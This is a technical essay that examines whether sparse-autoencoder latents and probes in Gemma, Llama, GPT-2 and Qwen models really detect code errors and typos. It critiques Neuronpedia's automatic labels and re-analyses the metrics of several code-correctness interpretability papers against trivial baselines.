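Neuronpedia is a website where users can search over 50 million latents and other vectors, including latents from all four collections. Each latent has a page with one or more automatic labels and output tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses. The page also gives the latent's activation density (the share of tokens on which it is active) and can show example texts.

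The promoted tokens come from a short calculation. A model scores every possible next token $t$ by comparing its final activations with a vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ for that token. To estimate what latent $i$ adds to the score, one applies the same comparison to the latent's direction:

$$s_t = \mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$$

The calculation skips every layer after the latent's own. This matters little at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer (counting from zero), but 23 layers follow layer 2 and can change a latent's effect considerably. The scores also depend on the scale of each model's vectors, so a score of 3 in Gemma is not directly comparable to a score of 0.1 in Llama.

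Density limits how good a detector the latent can be. Let $d$ be the density and $q$ the share of tokens on which the concept is present. The latent and the concept cannot coincide on more tokens than either of them covers, so

$$\text{specificity} \le \frac{q}{d}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} \le \frac{d}{q}$$

with a ceiling of 1 on both. If faulty code made up 0.35% of tokens (an invented figure), a latent with a density of 0.035% could catch at most a tenth of it.

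Example texts would be the most useful evidence, but the page for every latent in the table below shows "No Known Activations" instead. The latents must activate on some texts, because their densities are above zero and the labelling models worked from activating texts, so a live page may show examples. Without them, only the labels, output tokens and densities are known.

### Where the labels come from

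Most of the Gemma 2 labels below come from a method that OpenAI developed for neurons and Neuronpedia adapted, described in Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*. A language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, is given tokens from texts that activate the latent, each paired with the latent's activation strength, and writes a description. It is not given the tokens that the latent promotes, so a match between those tokens and the description is some evidence for the label.

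Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* describes a newer method, which produced the Llama 3.3 label and one of the Gemma 3 labels. The labelling model receives the 24 tokens around the strongest activation in each text and the ten tokens the latent most promotes, so a label like "raising or throwing errors" may just paraphrase the promoted tokens.

Johnny Lin, who runs Neuronpedia, acknowledges that labels often fail. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) describes a latent that the OpenAI method labelled as a mix of locations, political words and code, although the tokens it promoted were all cities. With the newer method, the labelling model returned hundreds of words of its own reasoning as the label for one latent in Gemma 3 27B. Neuronpedia shows three labels for a Gemma 2 2B latent unrelated to errors, none with an accuracy score. Two are about the beginnings of words,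 and the other reads "clins, splurges, PlGF, class, names".

Labels can in principle be scored for accuracy. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model, and found that just over 1,000 descriptions (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8. Latents are usually easier to describe than neurons, but the result is still a reason not to trust an unscored label.

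Code errors are particularly difficult for labelling models. A model can easily spot the word "error" in a snippet but may miss an undefined variable, so a latent that detects real bugs could get a vague label such as "code". A snippet that starts or stops in the middle of a function also looks broken, and the model might attribute the latent's activation to a syntax error that the original file does not contain.

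### Latents with labels about errors

The table gives shortened labels and a few of the promoted tokens. Eleven of the twelve latents are SAE latents from the residual stream. The other, latent 9669, belongs to a transcoder, a related network that predicts the output of one part of a layer from that part's input.

| Model, layer and index | Label | Promoted tokens | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 0, 6501 | Errors and error handling in code | "error" in several forms | 0.158% |
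| Gemma 2 2B, layer 2, 4482 | Terms and messages about errors in code | "error" in several forms | 0.093% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5, 3529 | Error messages in code | `ValueStyle`, `IntoConstraints`, `rxjs` | 0.147% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7, 10212 | Mistakes in text, especially typos | "mistakenly", "erroneously", "correct" | 0.574% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 25, 9669 (transcoder) | Code with words like "unable" and "error" | `toBeTruthy`, `getenv`, "Bulbs" | 14.429% |
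| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20, 7649 | Bugs and glitches in software | "glitch", "flaw", "bug" | 0.286% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20, 11423 | Programming code or coding errors | `InstrumentedTest`, `ResumeLayout` | 1.629% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21, 5801 | Syntax errors and issues in code | `noqa`, `getSelectedItem` | 1.213% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36, 7643 | Presence of syntax errors in code | Spaces and tabs | 0.675% |
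| Gemma 3 12B, layer 31, 9279 | Raising or throwing errors | "throw" in several forms | 0.035% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 11, 128574 | The error name `TypeError` | "ed", "Trey", "tbsp" | 0.002% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, layer 50, 34071 | Programming error types | "raised", "exception", `.checkNotNull` | 0.022% |

Latent 4482 has the strongest apparent evidence for its label, but it most likely fires on the word "error" itself. All ten of its top tokens on Neuronpedia are forms of "error", and the label, written without sight of them, agrees. However, Gemma uses the same vectors to read tokens as to predict them, so a direction that promotes "error" at the output also resembles what the word contributes at the input, which is only a few steps before layer 2. This explanation applies even more to latent 6501, which sits at layer 0 and has eight forms of "error" among its top ten tokens on Neuronpedia.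 After a single layer, the model has had little opportunity to compare a variable name with the names defined above it. Neuronpedia also has a latent at layer 1 with a label about error messages and error-handling code.

Neuronpedia's top tokens for latent 7649 also include "glitches", "flaws" and "inaccuracies", which are words from bug reports and game reviews. Broken code is seldom followed by "glitch", so this latent probably tracks discussion of bugs.

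Latent 9279 in Gemma 3 has the best documentation of the group. Neuronpedia shows four labels from four different labelling models, and three of them come from the method that hides the promoted tokens. All four concern errors that someone raises, handles or names. One cites the phrase "On Error GoTo", which is Visual Basic, while `throw` belongs to languages such as Java, C++ and JavaScript, so the latent may well respond in several languages. It doesn't follow that the code is faulty:

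```java
if (amount < 0) {
    throw new IllegalArgumentException();
}
```

This Java code is correct and rejects a bad input, as it should. A latent that promotes `throw` would help the model just after the opening brace.

The same reading fits latent 34071 in Llama 3.3 70B. Its token list includes `checkNotNull`, a Java function that correct programs call to make sure a value exists, and `printStackTrace`, which prints the details of a failure that the program has caught. The token evidence is weak in any case. On Neuronpedia, "exception" has a score of 0.09, the same as the word fragment "illy", and the latent suppresses "Fatal".

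### Labels that the tokens do not support

The density of transcoder latent 9669 nearly rules out its label on its own. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls an SAE latent "dense" if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and 9669 is active on about one token in seven. By the bound above, half of its activations could be on code with errors only if such code made up more than 7% of all tokens in the test text. The latent is also at the last layer, where promoted tokens are most reliable, and none of the promoted tokens Neuronpedia lists for it concern errors. Neuronpedia also gives it a second label, "to", which the same labelling model wrote using a different method. Perhaps the activating texts contained phrases like "unable to parse", and the model described the topic under one method and picked out the word under the other.

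The label for latent 11423 covers both ordinary code and coding errors, but the latent's density of 1.6% fits ordinary code better. Neuronpedia shows no promoted tokens related to errors for this latent or for latent 3529. Their absence is weaker evidence for latent 3529, which is at layer 5, and that latent may still respond to error messages as its label states.

Llama Scope has similar cases. Neuronpedia labels latent 5163 at layer 22 "errors and exceptions in programming contexts" and gives latent 56473 at layer 17 almost the same label. Latent 56473 promotes "insi", "AI" and "952", all with scores of about 0.07, so the label is the only reason to connect it with errors.

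### Typos, type errors, syntax errors and off-by-one mistakes

The labels of the two syntax error latents come closest to describing an error in the code. Neuronpedia labels 7643 "the presence of syntax errors in code", but the tokens it promotes most are runs of spaces and a tab. A latent that helps the model indent the next line would promote the same tokens, and a labelling model could have mistaken cut-off snippets for broken code. For 5801, Neuronpedia's list of promoted tokens includes `noqa`, a comment that tells a Python style checker to ignore a line. This is only weakly related to faulty code, and the other tokens on the list are unrelated to it.

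Latent 128574 comes from a separate dictionary that the researcher Andy Arditi made for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Neuronpedia gives it two labels. One describes it as a detector for the name `TypeError`, and the other is a colon. These are compatible, since a colon normally follows the name in an error message. If the first label is right, the latent clearly responds to an error being named. It has a density of 0.002%, or about one token in 50,000, so it could not cover much else.

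Latent 10212 is the typo latent, and its label mentions errors in text but not code. Neuronpedia lists adverbs for it such as "inadvertently" and "wrongly", which suit a sentence describing a mistake, as well as "correct" and "correctly". The latent might fire on actual misspellings or on writing about misspellings.

A search found no latent labelled for off-by-one mistakes, but one search over so many latents cannot rule one out. The labelling methods would probably miss such a latent anyway and label it something like "loops", because 24 tokens around the strongest activation are rarely enough to tell what a program is for.

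### Why promoted tokens cannot settle it

A useful latent that detects an undefined variable in a Python session before any error message appears would promote the word "error", because an error message is likely to come next. A latent that fires on the word "error" might promote the same word, since technical documents repeat their terms. Their lists of promoted tokens would look alike, although only the first latent responds to bugs.

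A latent can even suppress tokens related to what it detects. In another dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia has a latent labelled "debug" whose ten most suppressed tokens are all forms of "bug".

A paired test would separate the explanations. It takes a correct program and a copy with one bug, neither of which contains an error word, and compares the latent's strength on the two. Two further texts add error words:

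| Text | Latent that tracks error words | Latent that tracks bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | Inactive | Inactive |
| Same program with a bug | Inactive | Active |
| Correct program with a comment about errors | Active | Inactive |
| Program with a bug, followed by an error message | Active | Active |

Only the middle two rows tell the latents apart, and example texts from the internet often resemble the last one.

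Over $N$ pairs, the average difference is

$$D = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left[ f_i(\text{faulty}_j) - f_i(\text{correct}_j) \right]$$

where $f_i$ is the latent's strength at matching tokens. These have to come at or after the bug, because the model reads from left to right and cannot react to a mistake it has not reached. Here is a suitable pair:

```python
def last(items):
    return items[len(items) - 1]

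def last(items):
    return items[len(items)]
```

Python counts positions from zero, so the second function tries to read an item just past the end and fails when called. It contains no misspelling and no mention of an error. A useful control is `items[-1]`, which also changes the text but is correct in Python.

The same mistake in JavaScript, `items[items.length]`, returns `undefined` without raising an error, and in C it reads whatever is next in memory. If $D$ were large in Python and near zero in JavaScript, the latent would seem to track crashes. A large $D$ in all three languages would be good evidence that the latent responds to the mistake itself.

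None of the Neuronpedia pages for these latents reports such a test, although a small version would take little effort because the site lets visitors run their own text through a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* selects Gemma 2 latents by whether the model's solutions pass their tests, not by their labels, but it measures the latents' activations before the model has written any code.

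### A paired study of English typos

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of this sort on misspelled English, using neurons and attention heads instead of latents. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers gave models a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, "cygnet". For each Gemma 2 model, they kept 5,000 definitions for which it gave the correct word. They then inserted a random letter or digit into an important word, so that "young" might become "youneg".

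A typo also changes how the text divides into tokens: "young" is one token, while "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". A neuron could react to the unusual division instead of the misspelling. Tsuji and colleagues therefore made a third version with correct spelling but as many pieces as the typo version, such as "y" and "oung". They scored each neuron $n$ by

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

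where $s_n$ is its average activation on each version. The 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores became the "typo neurons". For attention heads, they compared how widely each head spread its attention, and took the 1.5% whose behaviour changed most.

To see whether these parts matter, they chose them using 100 definitions, switched them off, and measured accuracy on the other 4,900. Each cell gives accuracy on clean definitions, then on definitions with one typo:

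| Model | Nothing off | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off | Random heads off | Typo heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.73 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.67 |

Switching off the typo neurons does more damage than switching off random ones, but the extra damage is about as large on text without typos. In the 2B model, it is 14 percentage points on both clean and misspelled definitions. In the 9B model, it is 6 points on both, and in the 27B model, it is 2 points on clean definitions and 3 on misspelled ones. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the neurons may also handle grammar and word forms in general. In three of the four Qwen 2.5 models they tested, the neurons are somewhat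 more specialized, with the extra damage about 5 points greater on misspelled text than on clean text.

The evidence for the typo heads is even less convincing. In the two larger Gemma models, switching off random heads hurts performance more than switching off the typo heads. Each experiment also ran only once, and the method can't distinguish parts of the model that repair a typo from parts that the typo disrupts.

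So even a component chosen because it responds to errors, in a test that controls for token division, may not be specific to errors. The labelled latents in Gemma and Llama have not been through a comparable selection. A paired test on code would need the same control, since a misspelled variable like `rihgt` may also split into unusual tokens. Code also requires a different response to the error. A model should ignore the typo to answer "cygnet", but to predict what Python will print, it has to treat a misspelled variable as a different name.

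## Gemma 2 2B on Python problems: latents that predict failing solutions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2025), Kriz Tahimic and Charibeth Cheng looked for error-related latents without relying on labels. They had Gemma 2 2B write solutions to Python problems and searched its Gemma Scope dictionaries for latents that behave differently before working solutions than before failing ones. They concluded that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no matching representation of correct code. Their latents carry some information about failure, but the scores don't support the claimed difference between incorrect and correct code.

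### Reading the model before it writes

The problems come from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a collection of about 1,000 short exercises with tests. Each prompt contains a description, three test cases and a line that invites the model to begin. With an invented problem, it looks roughly like this:

```
Write a function to add the whole numbers from 1 to n.
assert sum_to(3) == 6
assert sum_to(5) == 15
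assert sum_to(10) == 55
# Solution:
```

Gemma continues the text at temperature 0, so it always takes the most probable next token. A solution counts as correct if it passes all three tests and incorrect otherwise. About 30% of the solutions are correct.

Tahimic and Cheng read the latents at the last token of the prompt, before any code exists. If the model sampled ten solutions to the same prompt and four of them worked, each latent would have the same strength for all ten. So a latent read at this point can be used to distinguish between problems, but not between working and failing solutions to the same problem. Anthropic's latent 1M/1013764, by contrast, fires on faulty code already in the text.

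Predicting a failure is also easier than finding its cause. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on models' raw activation vectors during code generation, without using a dictionary. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 at predicting whether a whole program was correct. Picking out faulty lines from a mix of correct and incorrect programs was much harder. When a program was known to be wrong, the probe's top three candidates included a faulty line 81% of the time in the best setting.

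### Two rules for choosing a latent

The search method comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which looked for latents that separate the athletes, films, songs and cities a model knows about from those it doesn't. As in that paper, Tahimic and Cheng used half of the problems to choose latents, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the remaining 40% for the tests. They also dropped every latent active on more than 2% of tokens in the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, to remove latents for general features of language that might otherwise be chosen by accident.

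For prediction, they ranked the remaining latents by a t-statistic. For a latent $i$ that should signal failure, it is

$$t_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{fail}} - \mu_i^{\text{pass}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{(\sigma_i^{\text{fail}})^2}{N^{\text{fail}}} + \dfrac{(\sigma_i^{\text{pass}})^2}{N^{\text{pass}}}}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the latent's strength when it is active, and $N$ is the number of prompts in each group. For steering, they used a separation score, which ignores strength and compares how often the latent is active at all:

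$$s_i = r_i^{\text{fail}} - r_i^{\text{pass}}$$

where $r$ is the share of prompts on which the latent's strength is above zero. Swapping the two groups in either formula gives the score for a latent that should signal success.

The rules can rank latents in opposite orders. Suppose there are 100 failing and 100 passing prompts. One latent is active on all of them, with an average strength of 12 on failing prompts and 10 on passing ones, and a standard deviation of 4. Its $t$ is about 3.5 and its $s$ is 0. Another latent is active on 40 of the failing prompts and 15 of the passing ones, with the same average strength in both groups. Its $t$ is 0 and its $s$ is 0.25.

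| Layer and index | Purpose | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19/5441 | Predict failure | t-statistic | 5.680 |
| 16/14439 | Predict success | t-statistic | 5.086 |
| 25/2853 | Steer towards failure | Separation | 0.201 |
| 16/11225 | Steer towards success | Separation | 0.221 |

The t-statistics are weaker evidence than they appear, partly because the search was so large. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with 16,384 latents each, which gives 425,984 candidates before the filter. If all of them were independent noise, the highest t-statistic would still be about 4.7. The formula also inflates $t$ for rarely active latents, because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ cover only the prompts on which the latent is active while $N$ counts every prompt. A latent that is active on a quarter of the prompts gets a $t$ twice as large as it should. The scores on the 40% of problems not used for selection are therefore much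 better evidence.

The search turned up latent 25/2853, which mostly promotes forms of the word "eight". When Tahimic and Cheng steered with it, the model filled its code with the digit 8, so it is implausible as a representation of faulty code. Tahimic and Cheng accept that the separation score failed to find a useful latent for incorrect code, and their case for an error signal depends on latent 19/5441.

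### The scores against a rule that always gives the same answer

On the test problems, latent 19/5441 has a precision of 0.703, a recall of 0.985 and an F1 of 0.821 for failing solutions. Latent 16/14439 has a precision of 0.362, a recall of 0.828 and an F1 of 0.504 for passing ones. The gap between the two F1 scores is the main evidence for the asymmetry. But both latents have an AUROC of about 0.6, so they rank problems about equally well.

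F1 depends on how common each outcome is, and here failures are more than twice as common as successes. The paper doesn't give the number of failing and passing solutions in the test set, but its percentages are precise enough to infer them:

| Result | Reported | Count that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that pass | 29.9% | 116 of 388 |
| Failing solutions that steering fixes | 4.04% | 11 of 272 |
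| Passing solutions that steering breaks | 14.66% | 17 of 116 |
| Passing solutions that break when the direction of 16/11225 is removed from the model's weights | 83.62% | 97 of 116 |
| Passing solutions that break when an unrelated direction is removed | 18.97% | 22 of 116 |

The smallest number of passing solutions that can give 14.66% is 116, which also fits the two results for removed directions. The total is plausible too, since the public version of MBPP has 974 problems and 40% of those is about 390. This is still an inference, but a fairly safe one.

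Given 272 failures and 116 successes, the reported precision and recall imply that latent 19/5441 predicted failure on 381 of the 388 problems, and that 268 of those solutions failed. They also imply that latent 16/14439 predicted success on 265 problems, and that 96 of those solutions passed.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 19/5441 predicts failure | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
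| Always answer "faulty" | 0.701 | 1 | 0.824 |
| Latent 16/14439 predicts success | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 |
| Always answer "correct" | 0.299 | 1 | 0.460 |

The latent for failure does slightly worse than labeling every solution as failing. Its precision almost exactly equals the overall failure rate. It activates on all but seven problems, three of which the model solves. The latent for success, which the paper presents as the unreliable one, beats its own baseline by more than four points.

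Latent 19/5441 predicts failure on 98.5% of the problems the model fails, but also on 113 of the 116 it solves (97.4%). Latent 16/14439 predicts success on 82.8% of the solved problems and 62.1% of the failed ones. If those rates stayed the same and half of the solutions were correct, the F1 scores would be 0.666 for the failure latent and 0.676 for the success latent. The asymmetry would disappear, and the small remaining difference would favour the success latent.

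The threshold is probably part of the explanation. If Tahimic and Cheng set it to maximize F1 on the calibration problems, it would likely be very low, because when the signal is weak and 70% of solutions fail, flagging nearly everything gives a high F1. The AUROC is near 0.6, against 0.5 for chance, so the strength of 19/5441 contains some information about whether a solution fails. A higher threshold would use more of that information but very likely lower the F1.

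The paper proposes using the latent as an alarm to help developers decide which solutions to review. At the reported threshold, they would have to review 381 out of 388. The latent for success would make a better alarm. It does not predict success on 123 problems, and the model gets 103 of those wrong. Developers who reviewed only these solutions would find a fault in 84% of them, compared with 70% of solutions picked at random, but would miss 169 of the 272 failures. Flagging every solution has a much higher F1 (0.824, compared with about 0.52 for this alarm), even though it doesn't help developers choose what to review.

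The result for the instruction-tuned model has the same problem. Only 38.4% of its solutions pass, so always answering "faulty" would get an F1 of about 0.762. Latent 19/5441 gets 0.772. This time the latent scores higher, but only by about 0.01, which is weak support for the paper's conclusion that error detection "remains reliable" after instruction tuning.

Steering with latent 16/11225 fixed 4.04% of the failing solutions but broke 14.66% of the passing ones. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* reports that pass rates on a related benchmark rose by as much as 15.6% when steering used a direction built from contrasting examples instead of a latent. To avoid breaking passing solutions, Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the failure latent exceeds a threshold. At the reported threshold, this would exempt at most three of the 116 passing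 solutions from steering.

### Null words, foreign tokens and formatting

According to the paper, latent 19/5441 activates on anomalous patterns such as null indicators and also on foreign-language tokens, which the researchers take as a sign that it mixes unrelated concepts. The evidence is a list of ten tokens, of which seven are forms of "none", including the Japanese なし, and the others include a Polish and an Arabic word. But Neuronpedia lists these as the tokens the latent promotes, so the list shows the latent's effect on the output, not the text that activates it.

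The inferred counts imply that latent 19/5441 is active at the end of at least 381 of the 388 MBPP prompts, since an alarm requires it to be active. Neuronpedia reports that it is active on only 0.404% of tokens in ordinary text. The prompts have much in common, especially the line `# Solution:` at the end. The simplest reading is that the latent responds to this kind of layout and activates slightly more strongly, on average, before problems the model will fail. Its automatic label on Neuronpedia, "structural elements or formatting cues in text", fits that reading and does not refer to errors or null values.

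Such a latent may promote "None" because a base model that can't solve the problem might write "None" after `# Solution:` or leave the answer blank, and either would count as a failure. This is a guess, but one could check it by sorting the failed solutions into empty answers and real attempts.

The paper describes latent 16/14439 as responding to formatting, and attributes its false alarms to the latent treating tidy but incorrect code as correct. That can't be right as stated, because the latent is read before the model writes any code. Prompt layout is no better an explanation, since all the prompts share a template. The latent promotes tokens including "edea", "4141" and the end-of-text marker, which don't suggest a clear concept.

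### Why the score rises with temperature

Tahimic and Cheng also varied the sampling temperature from 0 to 1.4. A model picks improbable tokens more often at higher temperatures. The F1 of latent 19/5441 rose from 0.821 to 0.986, and they concluded that anomalies remain detectable however random the sampling is.

Temperature doesn't affect the latent, because the latent's strength is fixed before the model chooses its first output token, and temperature acts only when the model chooses tokens. For a given problem, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.4 can only change whether the solution passes its tests. The latent predicts failure for nearly every problem, so more of its predictions are correct when more solutions fail.

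Setting the F1 of the always-faulty rule equal to 0.986 gives the share of failures at which that rule would do just as well:

$$\frac{2p}{1+p} = 0.986 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{0.986}{2 - 0.986} \approx 0.97$$

A failure rate of about 97% would explain the improvement without any gain in detection, and that rate seems realistic. *PennyCoder* (2025), a paper on a model that writes programs for quantum computers, reports a pass rate of 43.18% at temperature 0 and 5.68% at temperature 1 when the model can sample from its full range of tokens. The effect of temperature varies a lot between models. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) tested thirteen models on a general knowledge and reasoning exam. Six lost between 17 and 38 points from temperature 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. A small base model that solves only 30% of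 the problems at temperature 0 could easily fall to 3% at 1.4.

The latent for success became a worse predictor as the temperature rose, which the paper takes as confirmation that the latent is superficial. A low pass rate would also lead to this decline. If only 3% of solutions pass, always answering "correct" has an F1 of about 0.06, and any weak predictor of success will drop towards that level.

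### A probe that reads the whole hidden state

The model's activations may contain more information about whether its solution will fail than a single latent with an AUROC of 0.6 captures. That information could be spread over many latents, or lie in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. A probe trained on all the activations at the same point in the prompt is one way to look for it.

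Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States*, did this with Qwen3-4B, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba, on 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that range from easy to hard. Di Cicco took the 2,560 numbers of the hidden state at the last prompt token, reduced them to the combinations that explain 95% of their variance, and trained a logistic regression probe on these to predict whether the model's first solution would pass. Di Cicco repeated this on 50 random splits, each time testing the probe on the fifth of the tasks held out from training.

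Harder problems tend to have longer descriptions, so a probe could score well just by estimating the length of the prompt. To rule this out, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each of the 2,560 entries $h_d$ as a function of the prompt's length $\ell$ in tokens and kept only the remainder:

$$\tilde{h}_d = h_d - (\hat{\alpha}_d + \hat{\beta}_d\,\ell)$$

The model passed 15.8% of the tasks at its first attempt. The probe's AUROC was 0.931 before correcting for the linear effect of prompt length and 0.911 after, while prompt length alone reached 0.754, so most of the signal remains after the correction. However, the correction does not remove the effect of answer length. Di Cicco capped answers at 768 tokens, and at least 138 of the 374 failed first attempts reached that limit, so part of the probe's score could come from predicting which answers would be too long.

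The gap between Gemma's 0.6 and the 0.931 or 0.911 doesn't establish that dictionaries lose most of the signal, because the methods, models and tasks all differ. Gemma's score comes from a single latent, while the higher scores come from a classifier that learned how to weight a whole vector. Qwen3-4B is also a newer and larger model than Gemma 2 2B. AUROC rises when problems differ widely in difficulty, and LiveCodeBench is deliberately more varied than MBPP, which consists mostly of basic exercises. The fair test would be a probe on Gemma's own activations for the same MBPP prompts, which Tahimic and Cheng do not report.

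A probe can also score high without detecting code errors, because much of its forecast can come from the subject of the problem. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes on two Qwen2.5-Coder models to predict whether the model would solve a LiveCodeBench problem at least once in five attempts. The probes got AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90. A simple classifier given only which words each problem contained got 0.86 and 0.84. Di Cicco's correction accounts for length but not vocabulary, and the Gemma study controls for neither.

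Di Cicco also studied the model when it does see faulty code. If its first attempt failed, the model got a second one, with the failed program and the error output added to the prompt. Di Cicco measured the change in the hidden state between the two attempts and compared the average change for 128 successful repairs with that for 108 unsuccessful ones. The difference between the averages was a vector far longer than chance would produce. But the successful repairs involved shorter programs, more crashes and fewer wrong answers. After Di Cicco removed the linear effects of program length and failure type, the difference was no longer distinguishable from chance. The original difference therefore mostly reflected the type of failure rather than how well the model understood the repair.

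### One language and one pool of failures

Tahimic and Cheng use the single label "incorrect" for every type of failure, including a missing parenthesis, a crash on an undefined name, a wrong total, and a solution that contains no code. A latent that predicts only one of these could still get a modest score on the whole set of solutions.

The method they borrowed has a step that addresses this problem. Ferrando and colleagues computed the separation score for athletes, films, songs and cities separately, and ranked each latent by the lowest of its four scores:

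$$\text{chosen latent} = \arg\max_i \; \min_k \; s_i^{(k)}$$

where $k$ runs over the types. A latent that works for films but not for songs ranks low under this rule, so the winner has to be general. With syntactic, crashing and logical errors as the types, the same rule would search for a latent that predicts failures of every kind. The labels would cost almost nothing, because Python reports a syntax error, an exception or a failed assertion for every solution that doesn't pass. (Passing solutions have no type, so they would serve as the common comparison group.)

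Evaluating latent 19/5441 on each kind of error would require comparing its strength before that kind of failure with its strength before successes. Recall alone would not be enough. The latent missed only four of the 272 failures, so its recall would be high for any common kind of error, but it also flags 97% of the solutions that work.

The study provides even less evidence about other programming languages, because every prompt asks for Python. A latent that tracks problem difficulty might still work if the prompt asked for the same function in Java, since the problem is equally hard to understand. One that tracks the layout of these prompts, as 19/5441 seems to, might stop working if the last line changed from `# Solution:` to `// Solution:`.

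## Java functions before and after a bug fix: latents in GPT-2 and Gemma

The Gemma 2 study of Python problems read the model's latents before it had written any code, so the study could not distinguish faulty code from hard problems. Comparing a faulty function with its repaired version avoids this, because both versions attempt the same task. Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, using 740 pairs of Java functions and existing dictionaries for two models. The models are GPT-2 Small, released in 2019 with about 124 million parameters, and one the paper calls Gemma 2B. The paper cites Gemma Scope for the second model's dictionaries, which suggests the model is Gemma 2 2B.

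They report F1 scores of up to 0.89 and conclude that latents can reveal bugs without further training of the language model. The classifiers clearly detect some difference between the buggy and fixed functions on two of the three datasets, but it is much less clear whether that difference is the error itself and whether any single latent represents it.

### Where the bugs come from

| Dataset | Pairs used | Origin of the faulty version | Origin of the correct version |
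|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 488 | Real bug in an open-source project | The developers' repair |
| GitHub-Bug Java | 90 | Recent real bug on GitHub | The developers' repair |
| HumanEval | 162 | Bug planted by hand | The original program |

Each pair involves a single function. According to *Better Automatic Program Repair by Using Bug Reports and Tests Together* (2020), the makers of Defects4J reduced each fix to the changes relevant to the bug. They also supply tests, all of which pass on the fixed version and at least one of which fails on the buggy version. HumanEval here means HumanEval-Java, a set of short exercises. According to *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025), it also comes with tests, and its bugs range from simple operator errors to logic errors that require changes to several lines.

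Java code must compile before a test can run on it, so a bug that makes a test fail can't be a missing parenthesis or an undefined name like `rihgt`. Most of these bugs are logical errors, and some are run-time crashes, such as a call on a null reference. This makes the study valuable in principle, because Anthropic reported no test of its code error latent on a logical error.

Melo and colleagues don't divide the bugs by kind. They suggest that future work could separate buffer overflows from injection flaws, but those are security categories and fit these datasets poorly. It would be more useful to separate bugs that make a test fail with an exception from bugs that make a test fail because a value is wrong, which could be done by running the tests that come with the code.

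### How the method picks its latents

The first step ranks latents by how much they change between the two versions of a function. For latent $i$ and $N$ pairs, the score is the average absolute difference

$$A_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left| a_i(\text{buggy}_j) - a_i(\text{fixed}_j) \right|$$

where $a_i$ is the latent's activation on that version. The top $k$ latents go to the second step, and the researchers tried several values of $k$.

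The second step is to train a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts functions by checking latents against thresholds in sequence, such as whether one latent is above 3.2 and then whether another is below 0.5. The trees differ because each one trains on a random sample of the functions and considers random subsets of the latents. The forest classifies a new function by combining the trees' predictions. It receives one function at a time, without the other function in its pair.

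The vertical bars in the formula discard the sign, so a latent can rank high because it is stronger on buggy code, stronger on repaired code, or stronger on each in different pairs. Suppose one latent is higher by 2 on the buggy version in half of the pairs and lower by 2 in the other half, while another is higher by 1 on the buggy version in every pair. The first has $A_i = 2$ and the second has $A_i = 1$, so the first ranks higher, although only the second behaves like a code error latent. If the signs were kept, the averages would be 0 and 1.

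A narrow error latent also does badly under this ranking. If a latent responds only to off-by-one mistakes, with a strength of 5, and a tenth of the bugs are off-by-one mistakes, its score is 0.5. A latent for a common piece of syntax, with strengths around 50, scores higher by varying slightly from version to version.

### A database URL, and two individual latents

Melo and colleagues illustrate their approach with a listing that involves a database URL. An invented repair on the same theme shows what the ranking can pick up:

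```java
// Before the repair
String databaseName(String url) {
    return url.substring(url.lastIndexOf("/"));
}

// After the repair
String databaseName(String url) {
    return url.substring(url.lastIndexOf("/") + 1);
}
```

Given `jdbc:postgresql://localhost/shop`, the first version returns `/shop` and the second returns `shop`. The bug is a logical error, since both versions compile and run. A latent that fires on `+ 1` after a position in a string would fire only on the second version. This pair would give it a large absolute difference, even though it responds to the correct code. In another function, the `+ 1` might itself be the bug. The latent would then fire on the faulty version, which would also raise its ranking.

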